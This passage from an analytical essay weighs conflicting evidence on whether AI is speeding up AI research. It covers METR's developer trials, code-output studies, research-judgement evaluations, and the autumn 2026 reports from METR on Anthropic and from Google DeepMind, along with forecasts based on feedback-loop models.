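Probability theory also imposes a weaker restriction. Because the area under each of an observer's curves is 1, f(p|A) can't be higher than f(p|B) at every frequency, or lower at every frequency. So if Gregor treats frequent reports of faster progress as evidence against the feedback claim, there must be some lower frequency that he would treat as evidence for it. He can name that frequency before the data arrive. If he says that every frequency, including a year with no such reports, would lower his probability for the claim, his beliefs are incoherent.

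## Conflicting measurements of AI's help to programmers and researchers

Both camps could learn more from staff surveys if they knew how badly people misjudge AI's help. METR measured this once, between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. In a later update, METR (2026) reports that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, so they overestimated the time it saved by about 40 percentage points.

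*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier randomised trials in which developers using AI finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster. Those results are now dated, since most estimates from those years concern autocomplete and chatbots, as *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) points out. METR's result is also old by the standards of this field. The earlier trials and METR may both have been right, because a tool can save time on a fresh exercise and waste it in a large project that the developer already knows well.

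### Why the second trial is hard to read

METR started another trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

METR doesn't trust these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took.

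A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each by hand and 4.75 hours with AI, and the other two each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total by nearly half, from 80 hours to 42. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

METR therefore thinks its figures are probably lower bounds and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

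### Pull requests, commits and releases

Other researchers have used records of developers' output. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. A study by He et al. followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

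It is less clear how much of this increase came from AI. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. The subtraction removes the effect of pressure from the company's target, but it also removes any benefit of AI that reached everyone in the same month. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with people who hadn't adopted it yet, give gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

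The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and software took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat.

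AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which could be due to chance. This difference would fit the slowdown in METR's 2025 study if the developers in that study worked mostly on mature code. But in METR's second trial, new recruits had a smaller estimated gain than returning developers, even though some of the recruits came from younger projects.

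Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week one year earlier. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), the table shows output as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

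| What the researchers counted | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows. With that value in the earlier formula for research effort, and with equal weights and fixed human effort, even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

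They also found that the number of new apps on four app marketplaces had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not.

These figures fit the gradual camp's view, but they apply imperfectly to AI research. They count each release once, however much it contains, and a laboratory's experiments don't depend on customers finding them. The reviewing bottleneck does apply, since Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there too.

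### From a task to a project

Return to the researcher whose coding gets faster, but suppose that coding takes 40% of their time before AI and becomes five times as fast. If p is coding's share of the time and s is the speedup, then

speed of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 1.47

The formula assumes that the researcher does the same tasks as before. In practice, people do more of whatever has become cheap. If this researcher still spends 40% of the week on coding, they now produce five times as much code, and their "productivity gain" depends on the question:

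| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could they do their old mix of work? | 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) | 1.47 |
| How much more valuable is their output? | 5^0.4 | 1.90 |
| How much longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | 0.6 + 0.4 × 5 | 2.60 |

The middle answer assumes a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic model in which each doubling of code multiplies the value of the work by the same modest amount. The last answer is the highest because it credits AI with all the time the work would have taken by hand, even if nobody would have done it that way. For example, a researcher might ask an agent for an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs and that would have taken days to build.

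People can honestly report different gains in speed and value from AI, which explains part of the spread in surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

The figure of 1.47 is too low if AI also speeds up the work other than coding. If that work becomes 1.3 times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.85 times as fast. But AI may also create new work. Checking the agents' code might add a tenth of the project's original time, which would reduce the speedup to 1.28. Even without this extra work, if the project spends half its calendar time waiting for experiments to run and the researcher's work takes up the other half, the project finishes only 1.19 times as fast.

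The fivefold speedup may come from tasks that suit AI. METR (2026) estimated time savings for seven of its technical staff from 5,305 transcripts of their work with a coding agent. The savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they did with the agent. Using 13 in the formula as the speedup for all coding would be a mistake, because staff presumably gave the agent the work it was good at.

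### Eight times as much code

The best-known figure from inside an AI laboratory is Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. The company gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, and says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done.

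Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time on coding before AI. With the Cobb–Douglas function, eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times as much research output. This result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. Output rises 2.75-fold if code substitutes poorly (an elasticity of 0.5) and 2.91-fold if it substitutes well (an elasticity of 2). However, the coding speedup needed to produce eight times as much code differs greatly. If code substitutes poorly, researchers move their time away from coding, so AI must make coding about 23 times as fast. If it substitutes well, they spend most of their time on coding, and a speedup of 4.8 is enough.

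Estimates based on lines of code are weakest in assuming that a line is worth what it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and the research gain is 1.84 to 2.08 under Kwa's more cautious model. Researchers may also be building tools they barely need. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. Even if it is right, it measures researchers' output, which is only one input to a company's overall progress.

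In GitHub data studied by Demirer and colleagues, agents that work alongside a person raised developers' lines of code by 741%, or 8.4-fold, almost the same as at Anthropic. Kwa's formula would turn this into a 2.9-fold gain, but pull requests rose by 65% and releases by only 20%. An eightfold increase in code can therefore go with a small increase in finished work. This doesn't refute Kwa, because a GitHub release is a poor stand-in for a research result.

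### What staff surveys can show

The fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on without AI, which should exclude some unnecessary dashboards.

A fourfold productivity gain could mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one literal reading, in which AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. A respondent who was thinking of last week's coding may have meant something weaker.

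Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used an earlier staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. Here a weak survey was used to support a reassuring conclusion, so doubts about self-reports don't always help the gradual camp.

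METR's own survey has problems too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. In retrospect, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown among other people. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

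The 2025 trial isn't enough to correct these answers. If people still overestimate their time savings by 40 percentage points, someone who reports a fourfold gain has saved 35% of their time instead of 75%, which is about a 1.5-fold gain. But the error could be proportional. The developers in the trial thought their tasks took about 0.8 times as long with AI, when they took 1.19 times as long, so they were off by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing four by that factor gives a 2.7-fold gain. Nobody has shown that either correction applies to laboratory researchers using 2026 tools.

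### Choosing experiments

Coding may matter less than deciding what to try, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested separately. The test used eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each AI model or human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two for each problem, and the best expert attempt served as the standard.

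The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model that is twice as efficient reaches the same score in half the chip time. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The same runs show no acceleration in the models' final scores, which have doubled relative to the expert's about every 14.6 months throughout. Both results can be true because progress on a problem usually slows down. Suppose the expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs 20 more for the rest. A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours and finishes 5% above it is twice as efficient, but its final score is only 1.05 times the expert's.

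Observers who think laboratories mainly lack chip time for experiments should look at efficiency, which shows acceleration, while those who think laboratories mainly need better results than anyone has yet found should look at the final scores. The choice of measure greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of runaway progress from better experimental judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive. They also designed their problems to give quick, clear feedback, which real research often doesn't.

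### Choosing what to investigate

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI agents without a fixed score, using a method they call "shadow evaluation". They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

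The authors rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed those directions after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both finished early, with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A run on one of the questions with an OpenAI model and different software went wrong in similar ways.

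Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improvement, and that this could influence their research. They recruited collaborators with other views, who disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early conclusions. Still, the failures were specific, and such clear rejections are hard to blame on the reviewers' preferences alone.

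Other tests of judgement give mixed results. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared AI research proposals based on the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the human work but fell far behind in their concrete approaches.

Anthropic picked 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would do next. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first result therefore shows that models improved, but not that they have better judgement than researchers overall.

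### Speeding up a well-optimised program

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, allows a comparison with years of human effort. METR (2026) counted 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the later records are jointly credited to an AI agent and a person. METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate, but randomly chosen human records from the same period looked similar. The record history omits failed attempts, so it can't show how often agents succeed.

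METR (2026) then ran agents itself, starting from record 78, and compared them with people by cost. Each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents were better value than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. At the top of that range, they had made the program only about 1.2% faster. The older models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found genuine improvements. METR didn't test people and agents working together, which is how laboratories mostly use AI.

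Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up the training of a small model, with very different results. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the starting code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. Contestants had already made the NanoGPT program about 31 times as fast, so the agents had few easy gains left to find. Laboratories have some code with easy gains left and some without, and the NanoGPT result is a better guide to the code their engineers have already worked on for years.

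### Conflicts that remain after matching

Several disagreements shrink when the comparison is fair. The 2025 slowdown and the later gains come from different AI tools, and METR's returning developers went from losing time to probably saving it. The company's gain in pull requests is 1.46 after subtracting changes that affected everyone at the time, and 2.09 without that subtraction. The second figure is fairly close to GitHub's 2.5, which also leaves those changes in.

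TasteVal and the shadow evaluations measured different abilities. Agents do well when someone else has chosen the problem and a computer can score the answer. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had closed 97% of a performance gap on a problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The dates also matter, because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed the shadow evaluations.

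Matching doesn't show how useful the extra code is. Kwa assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly, so if they write much more code, it must be useful. Demirer and colleagues find that little of the extra code reaches users. To decide between them for AI research, someone would have to count finished experiments or adopted improvements inside a laboratory and compare them with the amount of code written to produce them.

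Researchers also don't know how biased current self-reports are or how much judgement on open-ended questions matters. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that agents can produce explosive progress by improving measurable scores. Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents already do this well. Neither side has measured how much past progress came from measurable work and how much from open-ended judgement. If most of it came from measurable work, two failed papers are weak evidence of how fast laboratories can go.

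## Two laboratories, opposite findings in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, two reports drew on internal laboratory data that most earlier studies lacked. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own research.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

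Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Outsiders who trust METR can treat its judgement as evidence, but the rest have only a chart that supports part of that judgement.

### What METR estimated

The chart shows the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes, describes the AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The AECI has too few links to the public index for their scores to be directly comparable.

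METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR concludes that the figure is "around twice", but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, a limit that is easy to miss in a headline claim such as AP's (2026) that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

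METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. If Anthropic is moving at only 1.5 times its old pace, AI accounts for 0.4 of the extra 0.5. METR also thinks other factors influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

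When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including them would hide some of the real acceleration.

### How the breakpoint changes the answer

Anthropic had already analysed the same index in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a chosen model, the *breakpoint*, and divided the slope of the second line by the slope of the first. Placing the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 gives a speedup of 1.86, with growth rising from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. Moving it one model later, to Opus 4.6, gives a speedup of 4.28, from 15.7 points a year to 67.4.

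In both results, the second line rises about 11 points between the breakpoint and Mythos Preview, which came out on 7 April 2026. That rise takes more than four months if the breakpoint is at Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, but only two if it is at Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Over two months, an error of one point in a model's score changes the slope by about six points a year.

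The next model, Opus 4.7, appeared nine days after Mythos Preview and scored about one point above the old trend, compared with nearly six for Mythos Preview. Observers could therefore reasonably treat Mythos Preview as an outlier, especially since Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research.

METR had more models to work with, including unreleased ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are compatible with one jump and no lasting change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

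They don't rule out a jump followed by a smaller change in pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave a ratio of 1.69. dprkay guesses that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently. dprkay also points to an Anthropic researcher whose "favored interpretation" was a non-AI factor that the company redacted.

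None of these ratios tests the feedback claim directly, because a fit with only two straight lines can't show whether progress keeps getting faster.

### A steady trend at Google

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, lists as its first finding that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and as its second that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved. Google built its own capabilities index from 123 models and 92 benchmarks and found a steady trend. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

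The public index is consistent with this. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 166 for Argon in October 2026. If the two scores are on the same scale, Google gained 12 points in eleven months, or about 13 a year. Epoch AI found that the index's frontier rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two scores can't establish a trend, but these give no sign that Google doubled its pace.

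They also raise a question about Anthropic, because a laboratory that moves twice as fast as another should pull further ahead. Instead, Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and brought Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. This is only weak evidence against METR's conclusion, because Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still scored higher and its unreleased models may be further ahead. Google could also have narrowed the gap by using more computing power, as its own explanation suggests.

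Yet *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Kavukcuoglu, said in a *Financial Times* interview of 29 November that recursive self-improvement had contributed to both better models and faster launches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But frequent launches don't show that capabilities are growing faster, because several versions of one generation can share most of their research.

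Kavukcuoglu's statement can still fit a steady trend. Suppose again that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. After software quality doubles, research effort must rise by 59% to keep progress at its old pace. If new staff and chips raise effort by 30%, AI has to raise it by a further 22%. AI would then be a major factor in Google's progress while the trend stayed steady.

Google hasn't said how fast it would have progressed without AI, so outsiders can't tell whether this is what happened. Its views may also have changed between October and late November. The two statements also had different purposes. A finding of no acceleration helps a safety report reassure readers, while an executive has reasons to make the company's technology sound powerful.

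### The reasoning-model explanation

AI progress had already sped up once. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when laboratories began to develop reasoning models and rely more on *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In a separate analysis, it fitted seven kinds of curve, including straight lines, lines with a kink and curves that keep steepening, to four measures of capability. Three of the four measures showed acceleration, and reasoning models seemed to drive it.

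In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist commented on METR's findings by looking at each laboratory separately. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, which roughly doubled its pace and then held that pace. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled too, but not until late 2025. Each laboratory sped up only once, so the frontier never reached four times its original pace. On this reading, Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later, and people are wrongly crediting its coding agents for the speedup.

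OpenAI's history makes this plausible. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain its doubling, so a laboratory can double its pace and maintain it without AI doing much of the research. This reading would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. If OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025, including its models would raise the earlier pace that METR compares with the later one.

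But Anthropic had offered a reasoning model since February 2025, about eight months before its trend steepened, so the explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later. METR could check this better than outsiders because it saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on the computing power used for each kind of training. It still concluded that AI caused most of the current acceleration. Both accounts could be partly right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI labour later kept it going.

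One way to separate the two is to look at *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can raise benchmark scores without changing this measure. OpenAI published its loss trend in November, and METR analysed an apparent recent acceleration in that trend, which reinforcement learning wouldn't directly explain.

A burst of progress could also come from applying a backlog of research all at once, even if people rather than AI did all of it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once in a model known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

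On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). If nostalgebraist is right, the AECI scores of Anthropic's future models could keep rising at the new pace without pretraining loss falling faster too. If both sped up, the change would be harder to attribute to reinforcement learning alone, although it could still come from larger chip purchases or better human ideas.

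### Doubting one part of the loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. Better models provide more research labour.
2. More research labour increases total research effort.
3. More research effort produces better models.

Davidson concludes that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have provided a lot more labour. He also raises his estimate of the second stage, because progress sped up even though computing power grew no faster than before. This counts against economists who expected a shortage of chips to block most of the benefit. He still thinks chips could become a bottleneck later.

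His argument about the third stage is aimed at people who doubt the first. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI labour didn't cause it, ordinary research effort must be producing more progress than people thought, so these sceptics should have more confidence in the third stage.

The growth law shows how large this adjustment could be. With λ at 0.6, doubling the pace of software progress takes about 3.2 times as much research effort. Suppose a sceptic thinks AI raised effort by a factor of only 1.3. That alone would make progress about 17% faster, so a doubling would also require research to have become about 1.7 times as productive for some other reason.

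This is a useful check on anyone who accepts the acceleration but rejects every explanation for it. But the adjustment needn't strengthen the feedback loop for long. In the growth law, a temporary supply of easy discoveries raises the constant c, which speeds up progress without changing the feedback strength, λ/β. Large-scale reinforcement learning could provide such a supply. A sceptic has to raise their estimate of the feedback strength only if they expect research to stay easier or to keep opening up equally productive areas.

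If AI labour didn't cause the doubling, the doubling isn't evidence that labour can make up for a shortage of chips. A sceptic about the first stage can therefore also reject Davidson's conclusion about the second.

Davidson substantially changes his forecast of when AI will automate all of AI research, but only moderately changes his probability of an intelligence explosion. He thinks it "still could go either way". Even without self-sustaining acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

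### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra draws the stronger conclusion that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

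She argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from two sources, better algorithms and more training computing power. If the growth of computing power stays the same, algorithms have to provide all of the extra progress. Write a for the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. The pace of algorithmic progress must then rise by a factor of

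1 + 1/a

Algorithms must improve three times as fast if they provided half of the earlier progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they provided two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Next, she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, using the Cobb–Douglas function from Kwa's estimate. With computing power fixed, research effort grows with the square root of labour, so tripling effort takes nine times as much labour. Her range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

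Kaplan's December statement affects the first step. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic uses for training. He gave no exact share, but if algorithms provided 80% of earlier progress, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall pace. Under Cotra's assumptions, before her adjustment for harder research, that would take about five times as much labour, compared with nine times as much if algorithms provided half of earlier progress.

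His statement also makes the feedback claim somewhat easier to believe, since a loop based on software matters more if software drives most progress. But it doesn't show who or what found the better algorithms. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips could still slow the search for new algorithms.

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. In that case, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The rise in self-reported gains doesn't clearly support this. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March and about a twelvefold gain in the autumn, while METR's trend implies a rise of about 17 AECI points over the same period. The reported gain therefore grew by 6–7% per point.

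The new figure is well below the 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, but close to the 7% that follows from tenfold yearly progress in software. It comes from comparing two informal surveys and treating AECI points as ECI points, so it is not conclusive. Still, a tenfold increase in labour is compatible with a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself.

### Why the same finding surprised some readers more than others

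Mowshowitz and Cotra both treat METR's conclusion as confirmation that AI is accelerating AI research, but it changed their beliefs by different amounts. Cotra calls it the most important update about AI risk in the past couple of years. Mowshowitz says he changed his views only slightly because he had already taken similar statements from the laboratories seriously.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence that an observer expected changes their beliefs little. Their posterior can't be higher than their prior divided by the probability they gave the evidence in advance. If someone gives the feedback claim a 60% probability and thinks METR has an 80% chance of finding a doubling, the finding can raise their probability to 75% at most. Someone who started at 10% and gave the finding a 20% chance could go as high as 50%.

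Mowshowitz criticises people who were surprised. He points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while Anthropic, six weeks before METR's report, had estimated at least 1.5. But a surprising result doesn't by itself show that an earlier forecast was unreasonable. Greenblatt's range was at least specific enough for METR's estimate to count against it.

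### Evidence outside the two indexes

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should see a substantial effect too, because its models are nearly as good. The argument uses figures that OpenAI published in November. Researchers' use of coding tools had grown about 900% since July, and code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

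This is some evidence against a general, AI-driven doubling of research speed. It would be stronger evidence if experiments had stayed the same size and quality. Better planning could make each experiment more informative, while a shortage of chips could keep the number of experiments flat. Anthropic may also have found better ways to use AI, although METR redacted too much for outsiders to check.

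In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to challenge forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam compares *task horizons*, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. At 80% success, benchmark trends imply a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted.

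This is good evidence against treating benchmark horizons as descriptions of real research, but weaker evidence against METR's estimate, which explicitly covers well-specified tasks. A laboratory could double its progress on those tasks while staying far behind the benchmark forecasts on messy ones. The slow growth of the internal horizon matters more than the size of the gap, because AI could be consistently worse at real work and still be improving faster than before.

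Public discoveries offer another check. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a note METR published in August, found that discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results. It found no dramatic acceleration for optimisations, the category closest to AI research.

The result for mathematics is already out of date. A December count on LessWrong, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The flat discovery rate in August was therefore weak evidence about the rate a few months later. Laboratories also have strong reasons to keep their best optimisations secret, so the public record of optimisations could stay flat while progress inside the laboratories doubled.

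### What each explanation predicted and predicts next

Some of these explanations led to forecasts before METR's report, while others appeared only afterwards. The table's second column describes published forecasts where they exist, and otherwise what the explanation would have led people to expect.

| Explanation | Before METR's report | From late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour is causing acceleration that compounds | Anthropic's later models would stay above the old trend, even without another jump like Mythos Preview | The trend steepens again, with superintelligence within about a year on Cotra's naive extrapolation |
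| The loop is stronger than expected, but chips may limit it | Davidson expected AI labour to contribute less than METR found | AI automates research sooner, after which progress either keeps accelerating or settles at two to three times its earlier pace |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic late | Each laboratory would roughly double its pace once | Anthropic's trend stays nearly straight at its new slope, with no second doubling |
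| Mythos Preview caused a jump, followed by a moderate speedup | Smaller models such as Opus 4.7 would stay nearer the old trend at first | Smaller models stop catching up, or the Mythos trend steepens |
| Computing power and investment explain Google's above-trend model | Google's trend would stay steady, with exceptions when investment rose | Google returns to its trend unless it increases investment again |
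| Benchmarks exaggerate progress on real research | Internal task horizons would grow more slowly than benchmark forecasts | The gap between benchmarks and real work keeps widening |

A forecast from early 2026 also supports the reinforcement-learning explanation. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's benchmark data, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. METR had seen no such slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

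Most of the other explanations fit the 2026 data partly because people chose them after seeing it. Their predictions for 2027 are a better test. A second, lasting increase in Anthropic's slope would favour compounding AI labour over a late benefit from reinforcement learning, unless growth in computing power had also sped up. If the slope stays at about 29 points a year, that would favour nostalgebraist's explanation over Cotra's extrapolation, but AI could still be keeping the pace that high.

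## Ambiguous evidence and predictable polarization

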